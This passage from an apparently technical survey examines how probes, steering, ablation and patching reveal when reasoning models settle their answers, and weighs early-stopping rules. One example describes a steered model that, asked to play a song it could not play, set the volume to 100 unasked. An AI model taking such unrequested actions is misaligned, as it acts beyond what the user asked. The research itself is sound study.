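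*Temporal Predictors* stopped runs at 512 tokens, and 566 of its 1,500 runs had not finished by then. Some of its wrong labels may therefore belong to these unfinished runs. This might also help explain why its probe stayed accurate for longer than Bulut's.

Formatting can cause similar errors. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) originally labeled an answer wrong if the grading software could not read it. In Kirin's data, the activations predicted, with an AUROC of 0.713, which answers would be unreadable, so a correctness probe trained on such labels could gain accuracy without detecting any error in the reasoning.

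Small changes in labelling can also affect a comparison with a text-only model. Ouro-RLTT sometimes kept writing after it had answered and gave a different answer. When Kirin labelled each run by its first answer instead of its last, 77 of 1,745 labels changed. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.758 to 0.777, while the AUROC of DeBERTa, a text model fine-tuned for the task, fell from 0.770 to 0.523. Only 29 wrong answers remained in the test set, and Kirin trained DeBERTa with a single random seed, so the fall may reflect unstable training. On the larger second set, also labelled by the first answer, DeBERTa reached 0.701 and the probe 0.683.

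### How far along the chain is

In the 2026 revision of *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard trained linear probes to estimate how much of its reasoning a model had completed. They divided each chain into ten equal parts, and the probes predicted which part a token came from. For Qwen3-4B, the best probe was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and was off by about one part on average. Accuracy fell to 21.2% on chains longer than 16,000 tokens, which the researchers had excluded from the training data.

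Much of the probes' success at estimating how far a chain of thought has progressed could come from counting tokens. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues compared the probes with a rule that divides the number of tokens so far by the average chain length, using chains from three mathematics benchmarks. The rule was off by an average of 18.5 percentage points for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 23.7 for Qwen3-0.6B, while the best probes were off by 15.7 and 19.2. The researchers therefore do not treat the probes' success as conclusive evidence that the models track their progress.

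A token's position in the chain can help a probe predict yes-or-no targets, such as whether the answer is settled, although it can't reveal which of four options the model will choose. Suppose answers settle at points spread uniformly between 30% and 70% of the way through their chains. A predictor that labels the answer unsettled in the first half of every chain and settled in the second half would be right at 90% of positions without using any information about the answer. Probes trained to recognise stages of commitment, like those of Scalena and colleagues, should therefore be compared with a predictor that uses only the token's position.

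The mix of questions also changes along the chain, because chains for easy questions end sooner. *Temporal Predictors* attributes the gradual decline in its probe's score to this change. After about 256 tokens, mostly hard questions remained, and most of their answers were wrong. Scoring the probe on the same set of chains at every cut avoids this problem.

### Shuffled labels, control tasks and description length

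The simplest check on a probe is to train it on shuffled labels and test it on the true ones. If it still scores above the assumed chance level, either that level is too low or information has leaked into the test. In Han and colleagues' main test on DecisionDepth with Qwen3.5-4B, a probe for the imminent mention scored 14.4% after shuffling, below its chance level of 23.4%.

Uneven labels can raise this score without any leak. If a model names option A next in 40% of cases, a probe that always chooses A will be right 40% of the time, even with four options. But when Kirin trained probes to rank finished answers by quality, shuffled labels gave 33–42% accuracy against a calculated chance level of 28%, and he could not find the cause. He therefore compared each probe with its own shuffled version.

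A probe with many weights can also memorise its training examples. Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, measure this ability. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since the labels have no meaning, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For an arithmetic problem, a researcher could give each expression, such as $2 + 3$, a random digit as its label and let the expressions recur in the test set.

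Han and colleagues tested for memorisation by training four probes of increasing size on activations from before the reasoning began. Accuracy on the training examples rose from 30.0% for the smallest probe to 95.9% for the largest. On new examples it stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, close to the chance level of 17.6%. The larger probes had memorised more answers but learned nothing that carried over to new puzzles.

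Description-length probing, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed in 2020, measures how easily a probe learns as well as how accurate it becomes. Imagine sending all the labels to someone who already has the activations. The first block of $n_1$ labels, each with $K$ possible values, costs $n_1 \log_2 K$ bits. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use its predictions to compress the next block, and repeat. The total cost is

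$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_i \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability from the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. Without a probe, 1,000 labels with four options cost 2,000 bits. In an invented example, we send 100 labels first, then 400, then 500. If a probe needs 1.5 bits per label for the second block and 0.5 for the third, the total is 1,050 bits. A probe that learns more slowly, needing 1.9 bits per label for the second block, brings the total to 1,210 bits even if it performs equally well at the end.

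### Planted signals

A probe that finds nothing might be too insensitive to detect the answer. To test this, Han and colleagues added the model's vector for the correct candidate to the activations and retrained the probe. With Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, this raised the probe's accuracy in finding the final answer from 22.1% to 97.5%. When they added the vector at a tenth of that strength, accuracy was 31.7%, and at about a thirtieth, it was 24.9%.

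The probe would therefore probably have detected an answer that the model represented in this form at a tenth of full strength. But the model may represent its answer in another form, to which the probe could be much less sensitive. On Logical Deduction, the probe's accuracy on the signal at a tenth of full strength was only 17.7%, about chance, so its low accuracy on the final answer there is only weak evidence that the activations don't contain it.

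### Splits, layers and folds

An earlier paper by Kirin did not split its data by question, so some questions appeared in both training and testing, and this inflated the probe's results. The paper also erred by always putting the better answer first when it tested the probe on pairs, because the probe had learned to favor whichever answer came first. The later study keeps all of a question's answers in the same split and scores every pair in both orders.

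Like Boppana and colleagues, Afzal and colleagues seem to have chosen the layer by its accuracy on the test questions. They had 1,000 test questions, so the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.5 points. If Llama's 33 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring layer would appear about 3 points more accurate than it is. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but it could still account for the probe's narrowest leads over BERT, for which no layer was selected. Choosing the layer on separate validation questions would remove this inflation.

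Researchers can also adjust a probe's score for known influences. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes* uses regression to remove the part of the score predicted by chain length, difficulty, problem source and answer format, then calculates the AUROC from what remains. This adjustment works only for influences that the researcher has measured and modelled correctly, whereas comparing answers to the same question holds everything about the question constant.

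Even with these precautions, a result can depend on an arbitrary detail. Kirin trained his probes on several splits of the data, and the software broke ties between questions differently on different machines. When he repeated the analysis with 31 random ways of breaking ties, the estimated benefit of adding the probe to the question features barely changed, but its confidence interval excluded zero in 16 cases and included it in 15.

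### When a probe fails to train

A trained probe can show that information is present but not that it is absent. Usable information depends on the lowest loss that any probe of a given kind could achieve, and training may not find that probe. Apart from sampling error, then, a trained probe's result is a lower limit on the usable information. Boppana and colleagues' probe scored close to chance with poor training settings but reached 88% accuracy on the same activations with better settings.

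Han and colleagues ran into this problem in their planned comparison of two models and two tasks. On DecisionDepth, only 2 of the 12 probes trained to predict what Qwen3.5-4B was about to mention reduced their training loss. For Qwen3-8B, the main probes ended with losses of 1.80 to 1.91, while assigning equal probability to every candidate would give about 1.79. A probe that fits its training data no better than guessing hasn't learned anything, so its accuracy on new data isn't evidence about the activations.

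The imminent mention was very likely in those activations, because the team had read it with 96.6% accuracy in the earlier DecisionDepth experiment. That experiment used the same Qwen3.5-4B model, but with a simpler probe, different tokens and the model's separate thinking mode switched off. The team suspects that the later probe failed because of the training procedure or the way they labelled the candidates, but has not tested either explanation. They ended the DecisionDepth half of the comparison without calculating any accuracies.

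## Changing the activations to see whether the answer follows

A probe can predict the final answer from activations that play no part in producing it. Suppose a model is asked whether a sentence about the Second World War contains an anachronism, and the sentence mentions an iPhone. By the end of the question, the activations may already reflect the mismatch, so a probe can predict that the model will answer yes. But the model can attend to the word "iPhone" again while generating its reasoning and answer, so it might answer yes even without the earlier signal. To test whether the model uses the signal the probe detects, researchers change the activations and check whether the answer changes too.

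### Three ways to intervene

Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in a finished chain, which changed the text the model read. The interventions below change only the activations, without altering the existing text or the model's weights.

Steering adds a vector to the activations:

1. Record the activations at one layer for many questions.
2. Find a direction $w$ that separates runs ending in one answer from runs ending in another.
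3. On a new question, replace each activation vector $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and let the model finish.
4. Compare the answer with the one the model gave without steering.

Removing a direction, also called direction ablation, takes away the part of $h$ that lies along it. If $d$ is the direction as a vector of length 1, the edited vector is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d$$

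With $\alpha = 1$, nothing remains along $d$.

Patching replaces the whole vector. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves the vector at a chosen token and layer. They then run the model on a second prompt, overwrite a vector at the same layer with the saved one, and let the model continue. Han and colleagues patched within a single chain when they swapped states between mentions of two candidates.

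If the activation is $h = (3, 1)$ and the direction is $d = (1, 0)$, steering along $d$ with strength 2 gives $(5, 1)$, and removing $d$ gives $(0, 1)$. Patching replaces $h$ with the activation from another run, for example $(-2, 4)$. Steering tests whether pushing the activation in this direction can change the answer, and removal tests whether the answer depended on the direction in the run under study. Patching tests whether a state from one run is enough to produce a particular result in another.

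### Reading the answer before the first word of reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combined probes with steering in five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models follow instructions and reason when prompted, but are not reasoning models. The four tasks had yes-or-no answers and needed little reasoning. For example, the models had to judge whether "keeping things clean" is appropriate, or whether a conclusion follows from two clues about the order of three books.

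Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The team took the activations at the colon, the last token before the reasoning. At each layer, they averaged the activations over training questions that the model went on to answer with yes, and subtracted the average for those it answered with no:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

This is a difference-of-means probe. Its score for a new question is the cosine similarity between the question's activation vector and $w$. The team randomised which option letter meant yes, so $w$ could not simply encode a preference for A or B.

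The probes were evaluated by AUC, also called AUROC. Here it is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run ending in yes than to a randomly chosen run ending in no.

| Task | AUC across the five models | Change in accuracy from reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10.4 to +11.8 |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1.4 to +2.6 |
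| Plausible sports statements | 0.808 to 0.961 | +7.4 to +11.2 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | −0.2 to +24.2 |

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Cox and colleagues suggest that it was lower for logical deduction because the models work out those answers during the reasoning. This fits the differences between tasks but not the differences between models on logical deduction. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on that task and had the best probe, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst. The smaller model was right only 62% of the time, so it may often have reached different answers from the same prompt, which would limit how well any probe could predict them.

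The team also tested how much the answers depended on the written reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations. On the anachronism task, a probe could predict the answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, but editing the reasoning to imply the opposite answer still changed 52% to 78% of them, depending on the model.

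### Steering along the probe's direction

To test whether $w$ affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the model towards the opposite answer on questions it had answered correctly. They added $\alpha w$ at every token after the prompt, in the layer with the best probe, and increased $\alpha$ in steps of 2 up to 20.

As a control, for each question they steered in a new random direction, perpendicular to $w$ and of the same length. Steering along $w$ flipped more answers than the control for every model and task, so the size of the push alone does not explain all the flips. The difference was greatest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random pushes had less effect on these larger models.

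The team's conference abstract, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports flips in over 50% of cases, whereas the revised paper reports only that steering often flips the answer. The flip rate depends on the steering strength, so a single figure means little without the rate for random directions at the same strength. A model reduced to guessing by steering would also flip half its answers on a balanced yes-or-no task, and the flip rates for random directions generally levelled off near half. The figures also leave out responses with no readable answer, which became more common as the strength increased.

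### What steering does to the written reasoning

The team had another model, GPT-5-mini, judge the reasoning in responses where steering had produced a wrong answer. It checked whether any premise was false and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Two kinds of failure stood out:

- In confabulation, the model invents a premise that supports the new answer. When the team steered a model towards calling a statement about Lionel Messi plausible, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player.
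- In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. Gemma 2 2B correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

Cox and colleagues checked the judge's consistency by having it label a random sample of 200 responses a second time, and it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. In the sample, 108 responses had both confabulation and non-entailment, 47 had only confabulation, and 40 had only non-entailment. The share with both faults generally rose with steering strength, which suggests that strong steering damaged the reasoning as well as redirecting it.

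The team argues that confabulation shows the model can still reason, because it has to choose a falsehood that makes the new answer follow. They also argue that non-entailment shows the direction affects the answer without going through the written reasoning. But theySteered the answer's tokens as well, so, as they acknowledge, the steering may simply have made "yes" more likely when the model gave its answer.

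One remedy is to stop steering before the model writes its answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a study of emotions, includes a condition that steers the model's thinking but not its final response. Even then, the answer could depend on the steered words or on the steered activations, which later tokens can still attend to. To separate the two, a researcher could copy the steered text into a new run without steering and force an answer. If the model still gave the same answer as in the steered run, the words alone would be enough to produce it.

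### Steering reasoning models

Cox and colleagues also tried their method on the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. The probes were much weaker than for the other models, except on anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect compared with random directions, even on that task. They suggest that reasoning models rely more on their written reasoning and less on an answer formed beforehand.

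The method may also suit this model badly. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) steered other reasoning models but left out GPT-OSS 20B. They thought it needed a different steering technique because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network.

The researchers studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a software tool, such as a search function, or respond without one. Linear probes predicted this decision before the first reasoning token, with an AUROC above 0.90 on both benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. The table shows how many of 100 decisions changed under the strongest steering.

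| Model and benchmark | From using a tool to not using one | From not using a tool to using one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music, but when steered, it reasoned that the volume function might be what the user wanted and set the volume to 100.

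As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered along a direction of similar size that separates true from false in a logic task. This changed none of the decisions. It is a stronger control than a random direction because the model uses the true-or-false distinction, whereas a random direction may not correspond to anything.

Qwen3-4B was harder to steer with its reasoning switched off. The strongest steering changed 18–29% of its decisions, compared with 26–62% when it reasoned. The effect seems to build up partly during the reasoning, as the model writes one steered token after another. If steering acted only on the token that states the decision, reasoning should have made little difference.

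These results may not extend to questions that require calculation. Whether to use a tool depends mainly on the request and the list of tools, which are both in the prompt. Datta and colleagues likewise found that forced answers almost never changed when a model had to choose a tool.

### Removing the direction of the answer

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the answer from the activations, whereas steering adds a vector to them. They took the vector the model uses at its output to score the answer token, scaled it to length 1, and ablated that direction at the last token position. They then let the model generate up to 256 tokens and counted how often its answer changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse.

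They compared two Qwen2.5 models with DeepSeek-R1 distillations, which are Qwen2.5 models further trained on R1's output. The tasks were mathematics problems from MATH-500, planning problems from ProsQA, and science questions from GPQA Diamond. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of change across four layers in the second half of each model.

| Model | MATH-500 | ProsQA | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
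| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 7–23% | 5–8% | 0–7% |
| R1 distillation, 7 billion | 5–12% | 25–38% | 0–5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 5–25% | 10–30% | 0% |
| R1 distillation, 32 billion | 10–40% | 10–55% | 5–10% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the direction helps cause the answer, though more on some tasks than others. The 55% rate comes from only 20 questions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 74%. It is also the highest of 48 rates, and the interval does not account for that selection.

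The strength of the edit is a bigger problem. The team tried $\alpha$ values of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. Only $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction. In the example above, $\alpha = 10$ turns $(3, 1)$ into $(-27, 1)$, pushing the vector strongly away from the answer. If the vector had initially pointed slightly away from the answer, the same formula would push it strongly towards the answer. The experiment is therefore partly a steering experiment, and the team acknowledges that reporting the strongest effect may overstate its size.

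Some of the changes came from damaged output. ProsQA uses invented words such as "wumpus", and in one response at $\alpha = 5$ the large R1 distillation began sensibly and then kept repeating "umpus". In another, at $\alpha = 10$, it kept its sentence structure but wrote "wumpu" for "wumpus". The ablated direction helps the model write the answer word, so reversing it can stop the model from spelling the answer, whether or not the answer was already settled. Editing a random direction at the same strengths would show how much of the effect is general damage. Ablating the direction of another candidate's name would show how much comes from interfering with names of this kind.

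### Moving a state from a chain into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used patching to test whether a single state from a chain of thought is enough to produce the answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the 1,319 test problems from GSM8K twice, once telling them to reason and once telling them to give only the answer. They copied the state of one token in the reasoning into the last token of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer. They repeated this for every token of the chain and about half the layers.

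| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when answering directly | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Accuracy with reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Problems where at least one patch gave the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row includes nearly all the problems that the models got wrong with reasoning. The paper takes this as evidence that the states contained enough information to solve them. But a chain of about 180 tokens allows nearly 3,000 patches. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed on more than 99% of problems. The average success rate of a patch, which is more informative, was 18–33% for Llama and 24–35% for Qwen, depending on the layer.

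A successful patch did not necessarily carry the answer, because the model could write freely afterwards. It often wrote out new reasoning, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. The patch may therefore have overridden that instruction and let the model solve the problem in the usual way.

Two results support this explanation. Patches from the first quarter of the chain succeeded most often (34% for Llama and 36% for Qwen), even though the model had written out the least work by then. Patches from verbs succeeded 42–47% of the time, compared with 12–13% for patches from the numbers used in calculations. If a patch worked by carrying the result of a calculation, we would expect the reverse.

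As a control, the team replaced the states used in successful patches with random vectors of the same length, which contain no information about the problem. The model still answered correctly in 20.7% of cases. It may have been able to answer some of these problems directly, but in others the disturbance itself may have been enough to start it reasoning. In the other 79%, the correct answer depended on something specific to a real state. A researcher could test whether this was information about the problem or only a tendency to reason by inserting states from the chain for a different problem.

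### Building a direction for each question

In a follow-up study, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks, including yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. They patched in each state of a question's chain, sorted the states by whether the patch had led to the correct answer, and averaged the two groups. With $c^+$ as the average of the successful states and $c^-$ as the average of the failed ones, the direction for that question is

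$$d \propto c^+ - 0.5\,c^-$$

They turned the last state of the answer-only prompt to point along this direction, keeping its length the same, and let the model continue.

| Mean accuracy over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| With reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| State turned towards the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| State turned towards the average of the failed states | 9% | 16% |
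| State turned towards the task's average direction | 46% | 50% |

The edited model wrote about 19 tokens per question, compared with about 200 to 250 when it reasoned. The last row is evidence against the idea that these directions only make the model more likely to reason. That effect should be common to all the questions in a task, so directions averaged across those questions should still help.

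However, the comparison with ordinary reasoning is unfair because the researchers needed the correct answer to build each direction. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question some states push the model towards yes and others towards no. If the researchers look up the correct answer and average the states that produced it, the resulting direction will tend to produce that answer even if the model had no information about which one was right. The failed states seem to push the model towards wrong answers just as effectively, since accuracies of 9% and 16% are far below what guessing would give on tasks with so few options.

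A good test would be to build the directions as if a wrong option were correct. If the model then gave that option as often as it gave the correct one with the original directions, the result would show only that its answer is easy to change. On GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, an arbitrary push should be less likely to produce the correct one. Llama still wrote an average of 39 tokens there, working through short calculations, so the direction did not just supply a finished answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict the direction from the answer-only prompt, without the answer key, and accuracy stayed at the level of direct answering.

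### Whether steering reveals a preference or creates one

Steering a model towards yes can make it say yes even if it had no leaning before. One way to check this is to steer on questions where the activations show little sign of an answer. In the study by Cox and colleagues, the probes for logical deduction had AUCs as low as 0.69, yet steering along their directions still flipped more answers than steering along random directions. Steering can therefore work even when probes can't clearly read an answer beforehand, so its success on the other tasks does not show that the model had already committed to an answer.

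The strength of the steering also matters. Because $w$ is the average for yes minus the average for no, adding it once moves a typical no state to where a typical yes state lies. Cox and colleagues' weakest setting was twice that distance. Esakkiraja and colleagues' weakest was four times, and it changed only 3–16% of decisions for Qwen3-4B on both benchmarks and for GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call. A change at a single layer may have to be larger than the natural difference, because other layers still carry the original decision. But results that appear only at eight or twelve times that difference come from states the model would probably never reach without steering.

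A direction that can change an answer also need not be what normally decides it. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's answer depends on particular features. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation vector into a few features from a large learned set. They found the features that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning, removed them from the direct run, and measured how far the probability of its answer fell. Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect, even when the edit was the same size.

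Some of the shared features could be ones the model needs for any answer, such as features that represent the question's format. Measuring how the probabilities of the other options change would test this. The edit is also made where the model gives its answer, so it cannot show that the answer was settled before the reasoning. A closer test would remove the direction at the last token before the reasoning, with $\alpha = 1$, and let the model continue without further changes. If the final answer stayed the same, the model might not have used the direction, or it might have worked out the answer again from the question.

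| Objection | Control | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Any edit of this size would change the answer | A random edit of the same size | Cox and colleagues; Mehrafarin and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| Any direction the model uses would change the answer | A direction from an unrelated decision | Esakkiraja and colleagues |
| The edit makes the activations unusually large | An edit that keeps their length the same | Mehrafarin and Konstas |
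| The edit acts on the answer tokens, not on an earlier decision | No steering while the model writes its answer | *Sparks of Rationality*, for emotions |
| The direction can move the answer but does not normally decide it | Removal instead of addition | Wang and colleagues; Li and colleagues in part, because most of their strengths reverse the direction |

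## Stopping early as a practical test

If an answer is settled partway through a chain of thought, stopping there should not reduce accuracy. Researchers can test this without editing any activations by ending the reasoning early and comparing the accuracy of the answers with accuracy after full reasoning.

### The stopping rule

A stopping rule needs a score that software can compute while the model is still writing. Let $m_i$ be the score after step $i$, between 0 and 1. It might be a probe's probability for its leading option, the model's confidence in a forced answer, or the share of recent forced answers that agree. In the form that Datta and colleagues use, the rule stops at the first step where the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

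$$s = \min\{\,i : m_i > \tau\,\}$$

If the score never exceeds the threshold, the model reasons to the end. A higher threshold makes the model stop later, which saves fewer tokens but usually preserves more accuracy. *SABER* (2026) reports this pattern for three models on olympiad problems, although accuracy changed little between thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95.

If $m_i$ is the true probability that the model will end in its current leading answer, stopping the first time $m_i$ crosses the threshold is safe. With a threshold of 95%, at least 95% of continuations from each stopping point would reach that answer. An estimate with errors doesn't guarantee this, because a single large enough overestimate stops the chain. If the answer is still open at 20 successive checks, and each check has an independent 2% chance of passing by mistake, about a third of such chains will stop too early. A probe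 can be well calibrated over all positions and still be overconfident where the rule stops.

The same confidence score can also be less reliable later in the chain. In *GLOBE* (2026), the average confidence of short trial answers stayed near 80% beyond 800 tokens, but the accuracy of those that passed the confidence test fell from 78% to 45%. One likely reason is that the chains still running by then were mostly for harder questions.

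### A worked example

Take four invented chains of ten equal steps. The rule gives the leading option as the answer when it stops.

| Chain | Leading option and confidence | Full reasoning | Stop at 80% | Stop at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B at 96% from step 2 | B, right | Step 2: B, right | Step 2: B, right |
| 2 | C at 85% at step 4, D at 97% at step 8 | D, right | Step 4: C, wrong | Step 8: D, right |
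| 3 | Below 80% until the end | A, right | No early stop: A, right | No early stop: A, right |
| 4 | A at 88% at step 4, B at 96% at step 9 | B, wrong | Step 4: A, right | Step 9: B, wrong |

Stopping at the 80% threshold saves 20 of the 40 steps, and stopping at the 95% threshold saves 11. Accuracy is three out of four with either threshold and with the full chain, but the 80% threshold changed two of the four answers, one from right to wrong and the other from wrong to right.

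### Reported savings and their conditions

| Study, model and questions | Condition for stopping | Tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | Probe at 95% | 68% | 97% of the original |
| Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | Probe at 80% | 50% | 97% of the original |
| Scalena and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | Probe detects the final guess once | 39% | 89% of the original |
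| Scalena and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | Probe detects it five times in a row | 26% | 98% of the original |
| Datta and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Linear probe, varying threshold | About 500 tokens | Less than 2% lower |

The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond at similar accuracy, while the text reports 68% and 50%. The abstract doesn't give its thresholds. A looser threshold on MMLU and a stricter one on GPQA Diamond would explain both differences, but the paper does not confirm this.

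Boppana and colleagues score the option the probe ranks highest, so the model never has to answer after the stop. Their result shows that the probe can replace the rest of the run, but not that the model would have given the same answer if stopped there. For GPT-OSS on GPQA, the probe even appears to have been more accurate than the model's final answers. The GPQA results are imprecise, since 3% of the original performance amounts to fewer than five of the 157 test questions.

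Scalena and colleagues do make the model answer. Their probe is meant to detect the stage after the commitment boundary, where the forced answer already matches the final one. The table shows how often the probe fired too early or not at all when two detections in a row were required. The first figure in each cell is for MATH-500, which supplied the training data, and the second is the range across the other three datasets.

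| Model | Fires before the boundary | Never fires | Median tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% / 3–20% | 0% / 0% | 35% / 6–35% |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 16% / 0% | 25% / 1–2% | 55% / 40–44% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% / 0–21% | 0% / 0–2% | 48% / 13–55% |

The abstract's "up to 55%" is the best median in the table, while the conclusion gives 35%. On ZebraLogic, stopping gpt-oss-20b early saved only 6% of tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. The probe still did better than cutting every chain at a fixed percentage of its length, which reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 80% to as low as 57%. Scalena and colleagues warn that even a few premature stops may be unacceptable in medical, legal or safety-critical uses.

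Datta and colleagues trained their probe to predict whether the current forced answer matches the final one. When stopping early saved 1,000 tokens on mathematics questions, accuracy fell by about 4%. A single probe trained on all four tasks did about as well as separate probes for each.

### The gap between hindsight and a usable rule

Early stopping could save much more if the stopping rule could use the answer key and the rest of the chain. *Settle* (2026) calculates the effect of using both to stop each chain at the first point from which the forced answer stayed correct. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, accuracy would rise from 85.6% to 94.4%, and the average chain would shrink from 4,151 to 1,704 tokens.

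Those figures come from chains limited to about 8,000 tokens. With twice that limit, full reasoning reached 94.0% and the hindsight rule 95.4%. So most of the gain under the shorter limit probably came from getting answers from chains that ran out of tokens, and little came from stopping the model before it abandoned a correct answer.

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar benchmark, which picks the smallest reasoning budget that gives a correct answer. On mathematics and science questions, it raises gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 82.4% to 89.4%. Some of that improvement comes from having several attempts. Two independent random guesses at a yes-or-no question include a correct one 75% of the time, so a rule that is allowed to pick the correct guess looks accurate even when reasoning adds nothing.

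### Ten methods on the same chains

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten stopping methods on five models and eight tasks. They generated one full chain for each question and replayed it to every method, showing only the text up to the current point. They also counted the tokens each method used to decide whether to stop. This overhead can be small, averaging 3.8% of all tokens in *SABER*, but methods that repeatedly generate complete trial answers can use many more tokens.

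DEER, one of the better methods, checks the model's confidence in a short continuation at transitions in the reasoning. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to full reasoning, in percentage points.

| Model | Mathematics and science | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | −1.7 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −5.1 | +1.8 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −11.6 | −5.4 | −10.4 |
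| Qwen3.5-9B | −8.1 | −8.5 | −5.4 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | −3.4 | −1.7 | +2.5 |

On factual questions, Qwen3.5-4B was less accurate when DEER stopped its reasoning early (46.5%) than when it answered without reasoning (52.4%). In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), by contrast, DEER lost as little as 0.3 points of accuracy while saving 28% of tokens. A good result for one model and set of questions is therefore weak evidence about others.

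The two methods that read hidden states, Thought Calibration and TERMINATOR, did much worse, losing between 10 and 49 points on mathematics and science. Nguyen and colleagues retrained both only on mathematics problems, which may partly explain the losses. Even so, the results suggest that the savings in *Reasoning Theater* may not carry over to other probes and models.

### Correct answers that later turn wrong

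Some stopping methods are based on the assumption that once a model can answer correctly, more reasoning will not make its answer wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by taking every case where one method stopped with a correct answer and checking the answers from methods that stopped later in the same chain. For gpt-oss-20b, the later answers were wrong 0.8% of the time on AIME 2026 and 13.3% of the time on GPQA Diamond. For R1-Qwen3-8B on HaluEval, a test of factual accuracy, they were wrong 20.6% of the time.

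Random sampling of the answers could produce some of these reversals even if the reasoning had not changed. The team therefore chose stopping points at random and sampled eight answers at each. They fitted the best curve that never falls, simulated the sampling noise around it, and compared the simulated drops with the real ones. The real drops were larger by 1.17 percentage points on average. The largest difference was 3.55 points, for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA.

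These averages cover all pairs of earlier and later points, including pairs where accuracy rose. They could come from small declines in many chains or large declines in a few. Either way, later reasoning sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, although accuracy rises on average as the model reasons longer.

### What happens after the stop

A model can keep reasoning in its answer after its reasoning block has ended. Nguyen and colleagues searched the answers for reasoning markers and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". Among early stops, they found such signs in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers and about a fifth of Gemma's, but in almost none of gpt-oss-20b's. Word searches can produce false positives, since "actually" also appears in ordinary explanations.

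As with forced answers, this test can make an answer look settled too early, because the models could write up to 2,048 tokens after the stop. That is enough to finish many calculations.

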